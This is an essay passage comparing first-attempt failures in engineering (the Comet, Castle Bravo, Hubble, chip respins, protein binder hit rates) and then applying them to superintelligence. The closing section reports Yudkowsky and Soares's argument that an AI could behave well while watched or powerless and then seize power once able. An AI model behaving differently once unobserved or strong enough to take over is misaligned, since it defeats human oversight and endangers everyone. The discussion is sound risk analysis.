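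Better optical knowledge would have been only part of the remedy, because Perkin-Elmer already had experts who could have read the results. They had designed the instruments but weren't following how the opticians used them. The Los Angeles Times article *NASA, Builder to Share Blame in Final Report on Hubble Flaws* reports that John Mangus, a member of the investigating board, blamed the flaw partly on the management climate that had led to the Challenger accident. The following year, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that federal auditors still found NASA's testing fragmented and poorly supervised, even for the camera meant to correct Hubble's vision. Astronauts corrected Hubble's vision in 1993, which was possible only because the space shuttle could reach it.

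### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It entered service in May 1952 and cruised about twice as high as other airliners, so its cabin had to hold about 50% more pressure. On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator considered every cause its members could think of, decided fire was the most likely, and had the fleet modified. Flights resumed on 23 March. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

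The cause of the Comet crashes was metal fatigue, in which cracks grow as a load is repeatedly applied and removed. Government researchers at Farnborough put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to imitate flights. The cabin burst at the corner of a window after the equivalent of 3,060 flights, 1,230 of them real. The aircraft lost near Elba had made 1,290 flights and the one lost near Naples 900, though de Havilland expected a cabin to last for about 10,000. The researchers weren't surprised by the spread among the three aircraft, because supposedly identical structures can differ ninefold in fatigue life.

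According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), De Havilland pressurised test sections of the cabin to twice the working pressure, although the rules required only one and a third times. Its engineers and the regulator believed that a cabin that survived this would never fail through fatigue. When experts began to doubt this in 1952 and 1953, the company pressurised one of the same sections another 16,000 times. It failed at a window corner, but so late that the result seemed to prove the cabin safe.

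The earlier strength test had made the later fatigue test misleading. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, but this was an average over two or three inches of metal. At the edge, the stress at working pressure was about 43,000. Doubling the pressure would in theory have raised it to 86,000, well above the metal's breaking strength of about 65,000. The metal at those few points stretched permanently instead of breaking. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that this made the corners of the test section more resistant to fatigue than those of any Comet in service. The sections also ended in stiff bulkheads, which may have changed the stress around the windows. In 1956 British regulators began to require fatigue tests on a cabin not previously used for strength tests.

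A tank test before 1952 would probably have revealed the Comet's weakness. The researchers began their tank test about seven weeks after deciding to do one, so the Comet belongs in the "affordable test" category. But de Havilland had done a fatigue test and had no obvious reason to distrust it. The court found that the company had followed good engineering practice for its time. According to the New Zealand newspaper The Press, one witness said he would now sacrifice a complete aircraft of every new design to find its fatigue life.

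### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator later died.

The bomb's fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6. A neutron splits lithium-6 into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, which then fuses with deuterium and releases another neutron:

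⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H

³H + ²H → ⁴He + n

The rest was lithium-7, which the designers had treated as almost inert. But neutrons from the fusion reaction carry about 14 million electronvolts of energy, and any neutron with more than about 2.8 million can split lithium-7 too:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

This reaction makes tritium and leaves a neutron that can split lithium-6, so one fast neutron could produce two tritium nuclei instead of one. The extra fusion also sent more neutrons into the bomb's uranium casing, where they split more uranium and increased the yield. The next bomb in the series used ordinary lithium, more than 90% of it lithium-7, and also far exceeded its original prediction.

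Laboratories could have discovered this reaction without a bomb. They could already make 14-million-electronvolt neutrons by firing deuterium at tritium, and could have aimed them at lithium-7. According to Richard Rhodes's history *Dark Sun* (1995), Los Alamos had measured lithium's reactions but used a technique that missed this one. Castle Bravo therefore belongs with the Comet among the failures that an affordable test could have revealed, and in both cases people had trusted a test that misled them. Some of the harm was avoidable without new physics, because the commanders went ahead even though the winds had become less favourable overnight.

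### Nine cases from the other records

The same labels fit most of the failures in the mission records, operating histories and bridge cases, though several placings are debatable:

| Case | Label | Reason | Where it is disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Bridge, 1907 | On file | Redoing the sums would have shown that the bridge was too heavy | Engineers also lacked test data on such large columns |
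| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | On file | Navigators saw a problem within a week of first using the faulty files | Their tracking method made it hard to diagnose |
| Mars Polar Lander, 1999 | On file | The software requirements left out a rule in the mission's requirements | Investigators couldn't exclude six other causes |
| Tacoma Narrows Bridge, 1940 | Affordable test | A model in a wind tunnel could have shown the twisting | Wind had wrecked earlier bridges, so it was arguably on file |
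| Mars Observer, 1993 | Affordable test | Identical valves leaked within two weeks on a test bench | The leak is only the most probable cause |
| Millennium Bridge, 2000 | Affordable test | A trial with enough walkers would have started the sway | A trial with 150 people missed the problem in Paris |
| Hanford B Reactor, 1944 | Full-scale use | Smaller reactors had run at too low a power to make the xenon obvious | Physicists had considered that such an absorber might exist |
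| Snøhvit carbon store, 2008–11 | Full-scale use | Only years of injection could show how far the gas would spread | More test wells might have given a hint |
| Falcon 1, first flight, 2006 | Chance | Sea air corroded a nut, and fuel leaked and caught fire | Using an aluminium nut by the sea was a design choice |

Including the four longer cases, five failures had causes that were already on file, five would have shown up in an affordable test, two would have shown up only in full-scale use, and one was due to chance. Like other collections of case studies, this sample isn't representative, and it probably favours failures with clear, avoidable causes. Giving each case the first label that fits also makes failures look more preventable.

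### Studies that count causes

A wider count comes from Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*. Ross and Nieberding, both former NASA executives, had reviewed 54 failures and serious incidents, covering 26 launch vehicles, 16 spacecraft and 12 other systems. The study divides their root causes into twelve groups:

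| Root cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Too little testing of the whole system | 15.7% |
| Engineering errors | 13.4% |
| Poor systems engineering | 12.0% |
| Too little testing of parts | 11.9% |
| Process errors | 9.9% |
| Hardware failures | 8.8% |
| Rushed schedules and low budgets | 7.3% |
| Poor programme management | 6.2% |
| Software failures | 4.0% |
| Poor communication | 2.5% |
| Too little independent review | 1.6% |
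| Other | 6.7% |

Williams and colleagues attribute 87% of the total to human factors, which they define as everything except hardware and software failures. They found only one case in which a random part failure was the sole root cause. It isn't clear whether the shares are based on all 54 cases or on the 21 launch-vehicle cases used later in the study.

The coding method favours human causes. Ross and Nieberding decided what people should have done to prevent each failure, and treated the absence of that action as the root cause. Almost any failure appears to have a human cause under that rule, since somebody could nearly always have run another test. The scores also rest on these two experts' judgement, and no separate coders scored the failures for comparison.

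The loss of a Titan rocket in 1999 shows how much the method of assigning causes matters. Someone had entered an exponent in its flight software as zero instead of one, the software checks missed the error, and staff at the launch site noticed something odd but didn't follow it up. Williams and colleagues attributed the loss to testing, engineering, process, software and communication, but Go and colleagues, in their study of American launches, gave each failure a single label, such as design or process.

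Neither study assessed what it would have taken to foresee each failure, so neither can show what share of failures belongs under each of the four labels used here. They do suggest that pure chance is a minor cause. Williams and colleagues found that test flights failed for much the same reasons as operational ones, which makes records from mature rockets somewhat more relevant to first attempts.

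### Reasonable beliefs that were false

The sociologist John Downer argues that some accidents would happen even if everyone involved did their job well. His main example, in *737-Cabriolet* (2011), is an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its roof over Hawaii in 1988. Boeing had designed the fuselage so that a growing crack would open a small flap and let the air out safely. It had also tested a new fuselage section well beyond the aircraft's intended life. But the glue in this old aircraft's joints had failed, and a row of many small cracks joined up before any flap could open.

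Downer points out that no test exactly reproduces real use, so engineers have to judge which differences matter. Those judgements depend on beliefs about materials, loads and the test itself, and engineers can test those beliefs only by relying on others. Because this process never ends, a false belief can survive any amount of careful testing. Downer calls accidents caused by these limits of knowledge epistemic accidents. He expects them to be more common in innovative systems, and expects engineers to learn something new from each one.

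The Comet and Castle Bravo fit this description well, because people had good grounds, including tests, for their beliefs about the cabin and about lithium-7. The Hubble mirror doesn't fit, because the opticians had results that contradicted their belief. Even Downer's own example is disputed, since federal investigators blamed the airline for missing the damage, and a passenger had noticed a crack while boarding.

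An affordable test existed for both the Comet and Castle Bravo, which seems to count against Downer. His reply would be that nobody knew which test to run. Suppose a design rests on 1,000 assumptions. Ten of them each have a 1 in 10 chance of being fatally wrong, and the other 990 each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ × 0.9999⁹⁹⁰ = 68%

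A designer who can pick out the ten doubtful assumptions, test them and correct any that are wrong lowers the risk to 1 − 0.9999⁹⁹⁰, or about 9%. A designer without that ability might test hundreds of safe assumptions and hardly reduce the risk. Better judgement about what to test can therefore remove most of the risk, even if Downer is right that some always remains. Nobody knows the real proportions of doubtful and safe assumptions for a rocket or a reactor.

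### Interactions nobody foresaw

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called a system complex if its parts can interact in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see, and tightly coupled if one event leads to the next so quickly that people can't step in.

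His leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out because the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators assumed it had closed. Other instruments suggested the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

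Designers can't check every combination of faults in a large system. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and over 166 million groups of three. Backups may not solve the problem, because they add more parts and connections. Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

Ariane 5 is the best match for Perrow's theory. Engineers had kept an unneeded program, left a variable unprotected, required a shutdown after any error, put the same software in the backup, and let diagnostic data reach the main computer as if it were flight data. None of these choices alone would have destroyed the rocket, and about two seconds passed between the first shutdown and the break-up. The Mars Polar Lander also fits, since the legs and the software each worked as their designers intended.

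A simulation of the whole system would have exposed the fault in Ariane 5, so the interaction that caused the failure was foreseeable. The simulation would have needed the real parts or a model that reproduced their faults, which Ariane's software model did not. Most of the other cases don't fit Perrow's theory of accidents caused by interacting faults. The trouble at Quebec, in the Comet and in Castle Bravo came mainly from a wrong number or belief about one thing. Perrow himself thought such accidents were rare. They may matter more over decades of operation than on a first attempt, because unusual combinations of faults take time to occur.

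### Hindsight and earlier warnings

Anyone sorting these failures already knows how they ended, which makes the causes look more obvious than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this effect in 1975 by giving people accounts of little-known historical events. Those who knew the outcome rated it as more predictable than those who didn't, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them. Hubble's investigators admitted that their judgements "clearly benefit from hindsight".

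Inquiries also focus on the one warning that mattered, while engineers at the time have many others to deal with. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board noted that reviewers on such a programme successfully handle thousands of problems. If a project produced 2,000 unusual results and only one pointed to a disaster, reviewers who wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones would have about 100 false alarms to investigate. A better designer could help by correctly dismissing harmless results as well as by spotting the dangerous one.

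Warnings recorded before a failure can't be dismissed as hindsight. Seven of the thirteen cases had at least a partial warning, including all five failures on file. Ariane's engineers had listed the fatal variable as a risk, Hubble's opticians had photographs of the distortion, and engineers had noted the problem or the risk at Quebec and on both of the 1999 Mars probes. The warnings at the Tacoma and Millennium bridges were partial.

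Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that when the Comet inquiry opened, the government's lawyer cited Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, in which a scientist predicts that metal fatigue will bring down an airliner. But the novel did not give de Havilland a warning specific enough to act on, because the fictional aircraft's weak point was its tail and the story gave no reason to suspect the company's cabin test. No comparable warning about lithium-7 is known. To prevent either failure, a designer would have had to distrust a test result that most experts found reassuring.

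## Measured tests: whether first-try success rises as designers and tools improve

Nobody can rerun the Comet project with a better designer, but in some fields design tools have improved enormously within a few years, and people have recorded how often a first try works. First-try success has fallen from about one in three to one in twenty in chip design, but on one standard task in protein design it has risen from about one in a thousand to four in five.

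### Computer chips

Chips should be a good case for getting things right the first time, because engineers know the physics well and can simulate a chip's logic before making it. They spend about half of a typical project on verification, or checking the design before manufacture, according to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*. (Verification Academy is the training site of Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software.) At "tape-out", they send the finished design to a factory, which makes masks, the stencils for printing the circuits. If the first chips have a serious fault, the engineers must do a "respin", which means correcting the design and paying for new masks and another batch. First-silicon success means that a chip goes into production without a respin.

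The best-known figures come from a survey that Siemens EDA runs every two years with Wilson Research Group. For about two decades, roughly 30% of projects achieved first-silicon success, according to Siemens' *Part 12* (2022). Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives rates of 32% for 2020, 24% for 2022 and 14% for 2024. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports 5%.

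A respin is a much milder failure than a lost rocket, because engineers can examine the faulty chip in a laboratory and find out what went wrong. Still, Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (2025) points out that a set of masks for the most advanced chips costs tens of millions of dollars, and that the delay can make a company miss a whole product cycle. A Synopsys executive says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. Companies also order respins to improve chips that already work, and some don't count a fault if they can get around it in software. A first-silicon success rate of 5% therefore doesn't mean that 95% of new chips are useless.

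The decline is also hard to measure exactly, because Siemens changed how it recruited survey participants. Up to 2022 it used industry lists, including Verification Academy's members. From 2024 it used a company that supplies survey participants, and screened them for relevant experience. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating results from before and after the change as equivalent, and says the new method seems to have brought in more people responsible for whole systems. The change came between the 24% and 14% results, so part of the fall may only reflect a different mix of respondents.

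Siemens' documents give different dates for the change in sampling. Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*, which presents the 2024 results, describes a sample drawn from industry lists. If that is right, the break comes between 2024 and 2026, and the fall from 14% to 5% is the doubtful one. With either date, at least two of the surveys before the break and their successors show the same trend, and sampling error is too small to explain the latest drop. The 2026 survey included 320 people working on chips of this kind, and 5% of 320 has a 95% interval of 3% to 8%. However, an unusually large share of participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, so 5% may be too low for chips in general.

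Siemens sells verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in alarming figures. According to Flaherty, the executive who called the drop to 14% "astonishing and shocking" was presenting a new set of these tools at the time. Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who leads the survey, ended his 2025 article by recommending the same set. But Siemens was also selling tools when it reported a steady 30%, so the sales motive doesn't easily explain the drop. It also left its account team's customer list out of the 2024 sample and paid Wilson Research Group to run the survey.

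### Whether ambition outran the tools

Many engineers think chips have become harder to design faster than the tools have improved. The causes of respins support this, because engineers got better at avoiding older kinds of fault while customers' new demands introduced others. Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success* found that ordinary logic faults and timing-signal faults became less common between 2012 and 2018, while other kinds of fault lowered the success rate. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that logic faults were still the leading cause in the 2024 survey but were stable or declining, while faults in manufacturing yield, reliability, safety and security were increasing.

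Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a finished product can fail even when every block of the chip is correct and the software starts up in emulation. The parts interact under real conditions in a way that no team was responsible for checking. The first Ariane 5 failed in much the same way.

A falling success rate doesn't have to mean that engineers are doing worse. Suppose serious faults slip through independently of one another, and an average of λ per chip reach the factory. The chance that a chip has none is then

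P(success) = e^(−λ)

A success rate of 32% corresponds to an average of 1.1 missed faults per chip, and 5% corresponds to 3.0, so the average would have risen less than threefold. If a chip in 2026 had ten times as many places where a fault could occur as one in 2020, engineers would be catching a much larger share of faults, even though their first tries failed more often.

Larger chips don't necessarily fail more often, however. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2015) reports that in 2014, 34% of designs with more than 80 million logic gates succeeded on first silicon, compared with 27% of those with fewer than 5 million. Teams on small designs used fewer of the standard checking methods and had fewer verification engineers per designer, which may be why they did worse. Clarke similarly reports fewer respins in 2024 among projects that used formal verification, in which software proves mathematically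 that a design has a required property. Both comparisons suggest that careful checking reduces failures, though neither is a controlled experiment.

Inexperience is another possible cause of the decline. Carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips now design their own, and Foster thinks the decline has been worst among them, though he gives no separate rate for them. There is a similar gap between new and experienced rocket companies. But Prakash Narain, who runs a verification company, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification* that the new chip designers' engineers and methods are about as good as anyone's, and that more of what they attempt is new.

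Established companies have also been taking on more work. An executive at Cadence, another maker of design software, described customers going from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without hiring to match. Many respins start with the specification, the document that sets out what the chip must do. A Synopsys engineer put the share at over 60%, including cases where people misread the specification or somebody changed it halfway through the project. A better designer would misread it less often but couldn't stop the customer from changing it.

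All these causes would produce the same decline, and Foster wrote in 2026 that the survey doesn't establish which is responsible. Growing ambition probably accounts for a good part of it, since it best explains why newer kinds of fault became more common while ordinary logic faults did not. AI tools haven't reversed the trend so far, though success might have fallen further without them. In the 2026 survey, 82.8% of participants said they used AI in verification beyond trial projects, but only 9.0% used it across the whole process, according to Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*. Most use it for separate jobs such as debugging and writing tests.

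### A first chip that AI helped to design

OpenAI used AI to help develop its first chip, Jalapeño, which it made with the chip company Broadcom to run language models. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt, at peak output, as the systems OpenAI compared it with. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that all these results came from the A0 version, the first to come back from the factory. OpenAI supplied the numbers, but Shan and colleagues watched benchmark runs in its laboratory and confirmed that the language models gave correct answers at about the same rate as on Nvidia's chips.

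AI did only part of the design work. OpenAI credits its models with exploring alternative designs, speeding up verification and improving the arithmetic circuits. Shan and colleagues report that AI assistance shrank two of the main types of computing unit by 8% and 10%. Broadcom contributed long experience and circuits that had already worked in other chips. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* notes that this reuse also shortens development. The companies went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, or about 16 months counting from when OpenAI began hiring the team.

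Jalapeño also shows how much the survey's definition matters. By August 2026 a second version, B0, was already at the factory, with changes expected to improve performance per watt by about 25%. If OpenAI puts B0 into production, Jalapeño would fall among the survey's 95% of chips that needed more than one version, even though the first version ran large language models within three months of arriving. One chip can't establish a success rate, and a company would be less likely to invite reporters to see a first chip that didn't work.

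### Proteins

Many protein designers design binders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a cancer cell. The designer chooses a sequence of amino acids, a laboratory makes the protein, and researchers test whether it binds. The hit rate is the share of tested designs that bind.

Older methods of designing protein binders relied on approximate calculations of the forces between atoms. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that their hit rates were generally below 1%, and below 0.01% for some targets. Researchers compensated by testing many designs. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, they generated about two million designs for each target on a computer and tested about 20,000 of them in yeast. They also tried filtering the designs with AI models that predict a protein's shape, such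 as AlphaFold2. Baker Lab's *Deep learning improves protein binder design tenfold* (2023) reports that this raised success rates tenfold.

The clearest measure of progress comes from a single target, PD-L1, a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system. Martin Pacesa, who wrote the design program BindCraft, told the podcast The Chain that his laboratory's previous best was about one hit in a thousand. In BindCraft's first test, seven of ten designs bound. In November 2026, *ProteoCraft* reported 29 hits in 35 designs against PD-L1 (83%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 92%). The laboratories used different tests, but no plausible difference between them could explain a rise from one in a thousand to four in five. Because the target stayed the same, harder goals could not hide the improvement, as they may have for chips.

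Hit rates are usually lower on other tasks. *ProteoCraft* also covers nanobodies, a small type of antibody, aimed at a protein called IFNAR2. Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues (2026), in *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs*, describe a competition to design binders that work inside a receptor on living immune cells. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) covers AI agents that designed aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind a target. The first laboratory round of each gave these results:

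| Task | Source | Designs tested | Worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanobodies for IFNAR2 | *ProteoCraft* | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| Aptamers for myoglobin | *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* | 196 | 20 (10%) |
| Immune-cell receptors for CD20 | Kosonocky and colleagues | 12,000 | 707 (6%) |
| Aptamers for thrombin | *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* | 167 | 0 |

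The nanobody rate leaves out designs that cells failed to produce in the first place, so it is somewhat flattering.

In the receptor competition, each binder had to stick to its target and also work as part of a larger receptor that made immune cells multiply when they met cancer cells carrying CD20. Nearly all the designs passed a check of their DNA, but only 57% were still present in useful numbers after the cells had grown, which suggests that many never formed a working receptor. Only one of the 28 teams reported modelling its binder as part of the whole receptor. Even so, the 6% hit rate was a large improvement on the roughly 1 in 1,000 that the company behind the test had seen before. Hit rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4% across teams, so the choice of method and the team's skill evidently made a great difference.

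All 167 thrombin aptamers failed for the same reason. Each strand had standard end pieces that let the laboratory copy it, and these stuck to the middle of the strand and kept it from folding properly, so making more designs of the same kind would not have helped. Once the researchers accounted for this, the hit rate rose to 26% in the second round and 42% in the third. The hit rate for myoglobin first fell from 10% to 4%, because a stricter test removed strands that had stuck to the test material instead of the protein, and then rose to 34%. The researchers also tried 12 computer scores on the third-round designs and found that prediction could not have replaced the laboratory rounds.

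Some impressive first-round success rates are measured per target instead of per design. *BoltzGen* reports strong nanobodies against 66% of nine unfamiliar targets, after testing at most 15 designs for each. With 15 designs per target, a hit rate of only 7% per design would give a 66% chance that at least one works, assuming the targets were equally difficult. A drug developer needs only one good binder, so counting by target makes sense. A rocket company can't build 15 different rockets and keep the one that works, so the rate per design is the fairer comparison with a first launch.

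A tool that does well on one task can also fail on a similar one. *BindCraft* (2024) reports success rates of 10% to 100% across its targets. *Evaluating BindCraft for Generative Design of High-Affinity Peptides* used the same program, unaltered, to design peptides, which are shorter chains than the program was meant to design. It produced good binders for two binding sites, but its peptides for the PD-1/PD-L1 interface showed no detectable binding, even though BindCraft first became known for its results on PD-L1.

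A typical hit rate is probably nearer 10% than 80%. In a set of 3,532 designs against 13 targets, which Anthropic used to compare computer filters, 391 (11%) were confirmed binders. *Beyond Structure and Affinity*, a 2026 preprint, states that most designs still fail in the laboratory and that the usual scores don't reliably predict which ones will work. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, an analysis of 3,766 tested binders, similarly says that researchers choose which designs to make by rules of thumb. But 10% is still a hundred times the earlier rate of one in a thousand, and the improvement took a few years.

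### A ball, a ramp and a cup

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has run a workshop exercise in getting something right the first time. He and David Lorell describe it in *Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try*, a semi-fictional account based on several real sessions. Participants predict where a metal ball will land after it rolls down a toy-car ramp and off a table, and put a cup there. They may measure anything and try parts of the run, but they get only one full run. The rules discourage any test that covers much more than half of the run.

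Most people treat the exercise as a textbook physics problem. If the ball drops a height h on the ramp, its speed at the end should be √(2gh), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A more careful participant remembers that some of the energy goes into spinning the ball. For a solid ball that rolls without slipping, this lowers the speed to √(10gh/7), about 15% less. The ball then leaves the table at speed v and lands at a distance

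d = v√(2H/g)

where H is the height it falls to the floor. In the story, a participant called Alison first calculates a speed of 3.4 metres per second and a distance of 0.8 metres. Allowing for the spin would shorten that to about 0.68 metres. She makes the correction, checks her arithmetic and misses the cup completely.

The plastic ramp bends as the ball rolls down it. Alison had noticed this but assumed it couldn't matter much. If bending and friction took another 10% of the energy, the ball would land about 3.5 centimetres shorter, enough to miss a small cup.

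The successful participant, Robert, also starts with the textbook equations. But he films the ball rolling to the end of the ramp, where somebody stops it, and works out its speed from how far it moves between frames. He repeats this to see whether the speed is consistent, and films a falling ball to check that the simple equation holds for the second half of the run. He never has to work out how the ramp bends, because the measured speed already includes the effects of bending, friction, spin and anything else he hasn't thought of. Fermi's team did something similar when they measured how close their pile was to going critical instead of relying on theory.

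Wentworth has put the success rate at about 5% to 15% and said about half of the successes were luck. For example, one participant dropped a factor of two in a crude calculation, and the mistake canceled the other errors. About half of those who measured the speed from video succeeded, but Wentworth recalled only four such attempts, and the 95% interval for two successes in four is 15% to 85%. One group that measured the speed failed because its members couldn't agree and averaged the measured and calculated speeds.

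These are a teacher's recollections of an informal exercise that he designed as a metaphor for building powerful AI. One reader objected that the winning method, which involved rolling the ball to the end of the ramp, seemed to break the spirit of the rules. Wentworth reportedly agreed that the task would be much harder without it. The objection is good because the exercise is solvable only if the difficult half can be tried separately. A Mars lander's engineers can film a parachute opening on Earth, but they can't pause the descent to Mars halfway through to check its progress.

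### Mathematics

A mathematician can check a whole proof before releasing it, so a failed attempt does almost no harm. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. About 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics. The checking program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so it would reject an argument with a sign error.

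The withdrawal rate of 0.4%, or three in 722, understates how often the model fails on a first try. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. By that count, it made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them. That is an extraordinary success rate for research mathematics. It would be disastrous for a rocket company, but OpenAI could discard the other 91% of attempts before anyone relied on them.

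Easy checks help only if the designer uses them. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task. In the research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempts, and they favored their own output over better work by humans. A proof checker would catch a wrong proof however the model rated it. Few engineering projects have a check that strict, so the designer's willingness to doubt a first draft matters more in engineering.

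### Why the fields differ

The value of checking depends mostly on how many bad designs get through. Suppose a share p of designs would work, and a check passes all of those but also wrongly passes a share f of the rest. Among the designs that pass, the share that work is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one in ten of a designer's designs is good. If the check lets through one bad design in 1,000, then 99% of the designs that pass will work. If it lets through one bad design in five, only 36% will, even though the designer is equally good.

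For a computer-checked proof, f is practically zero. A chip simulator also predicts the logic very accurately in any situation engineers try, but they can't try them all. A circuit with 100 bits of memory has about 10³⁰ possible states, and checking them at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Formal verification can cover many states at once, but engineers have to know which properties to check. When a fault comes from how software, power supply and circuits affect one another, engineers may not have a model of the whole system to simulate.

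Protein designers have much less accurate checks, as the unreliable scores show, but they can test many designs at once and try again when a round fails. The receptor competition tested 12,000 designs in a single pooled experiment, and the thrombin team recovered from a complete failure in its next round. Chip companies pay tens of millions of dollars for one more try at the most advanced level, and the builders of a space probe may not get another try however much they spend. With a 10% hit rate, a team that tests 200 designs can expect about 20 to work, while a team that can test only one has a 90% chance of failure.

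The remaining difference is how people use better tools. PD-L1 is no harder to bind than it was ten years ago, so better tools directly raise the hit rate. Chip companies have used theirs to build more complicated chips, more often and for more demanding uses. Rocket companies have similarly kept introducing new designs, while the overall failure rate on first flights stayed between 44% and 50% for most of seventy years. Protein designers may do the same as they move from binding a familiar target to controlling living cells. A superhuman designer would presumably raise the success rate on any fixed task, but people could cancel some of that gain by giving it harder tasks.

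## The argument from these records to superhuman AI

People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly everything, often point to lost probes and exploded reactors. The comparison can support two different claims:

- Claim A: the people who build a superintelligence have to get it right on the first attempt that matters, because a bad enough failure would leave nobody to try again.
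- Claim B: a superintelligence would itself make mistakes when it took a new design into an untested regime, even if it meant well.

Either claim could be true without the other. Engineers might make mistakes in building a superintelligence that could itself design perfect rockets. Or they might build one that shares their goals but misjudges the first reactor of a new type. The records in earlier sections describe human teams, so they bear more directly on claim A. They are relevant to claim B only because they show why first attempts fail.

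### The case that builders get one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for claim A in his essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (4 May 2026). Two of its three main examples are Mars Observer and Viking 1. The argument's four premises are that the system is new, no one can access it after launch, failure is ruinous, and tests differ from the real conditions.

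A superintelligence would differ from earlier AI systems in important ways. NASA lost Mars Observer even though its engineers knew the relevant physics almost exactly and had flown earlier probes. AI researchers know much less about what happens inside their systems. Yudkowsky compares these researchers to medieval alchemists, who had many working recipes but couldn't explain why they worked or predict which new ones would.

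The builders of a superhuman AI also could not count on repairing it afterwards, because the fault might be in the repair mechanism itself. For example, a software update probably ended contact with Viking 1.

A bad enough failure would also be final. Yudkowsky's example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to need at least three days to cross it, and more probably a week. In May 1940 the Germans got through before France could respond, and the country fell. France could recover from losing a skirmish, but it couldn't rebuild the line and fight the war again. Similarly, a start-up that sells shoes can redesign them many times, but it can't try again after going bankrupt.

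One reader objected that France built the Maginot Line to push the decisive battle into Belgium, and that this worked. The objection weakens the line as an example of bad engineering, but France still had no second chance after losing the battle. Another reader pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked.

The premise about testing is the most important. Any experiment that humanity is sure to survive involves an AI that can't kill everyone, and an AI that reasons well will know this. Such an experiment therefore can't establish what the AI would do if it could kill everyone. Lending a man ten dollars likewise doesn't show whether he would steal a billion, because he can see that ten isn't worth stealing.

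Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement on the book's website, divides AI development at the point where an AI could kill everyone if it preferred to. Builders have to give the AI goals that are safe for people before that point, and those goals have to remain safe afterwards. Suppose a country tests whether a man called Bob would make a good dictator by first letting him play dictator of his town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

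Researchers could try to trick an AI into believing that it had a real chance to seize power. But an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than one that would see through it, and being told about a weapon is different from having built one. Researchers could also use a theory of how AI minds change as they grow more capable to predict what a more capable AI would do, but nobody would have tested that theory on an AI that could actually seize power.

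Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with Newton's laws, which had passed an enormous number of tests before anyone found their limits. An engineer who relied on them to send a parcel to another star at close to the speed of light would have failed. The few warnings were small anomalies, such as a drift in Mercury's orbit that the laws didn't predict.

### One try is not always a bad bet

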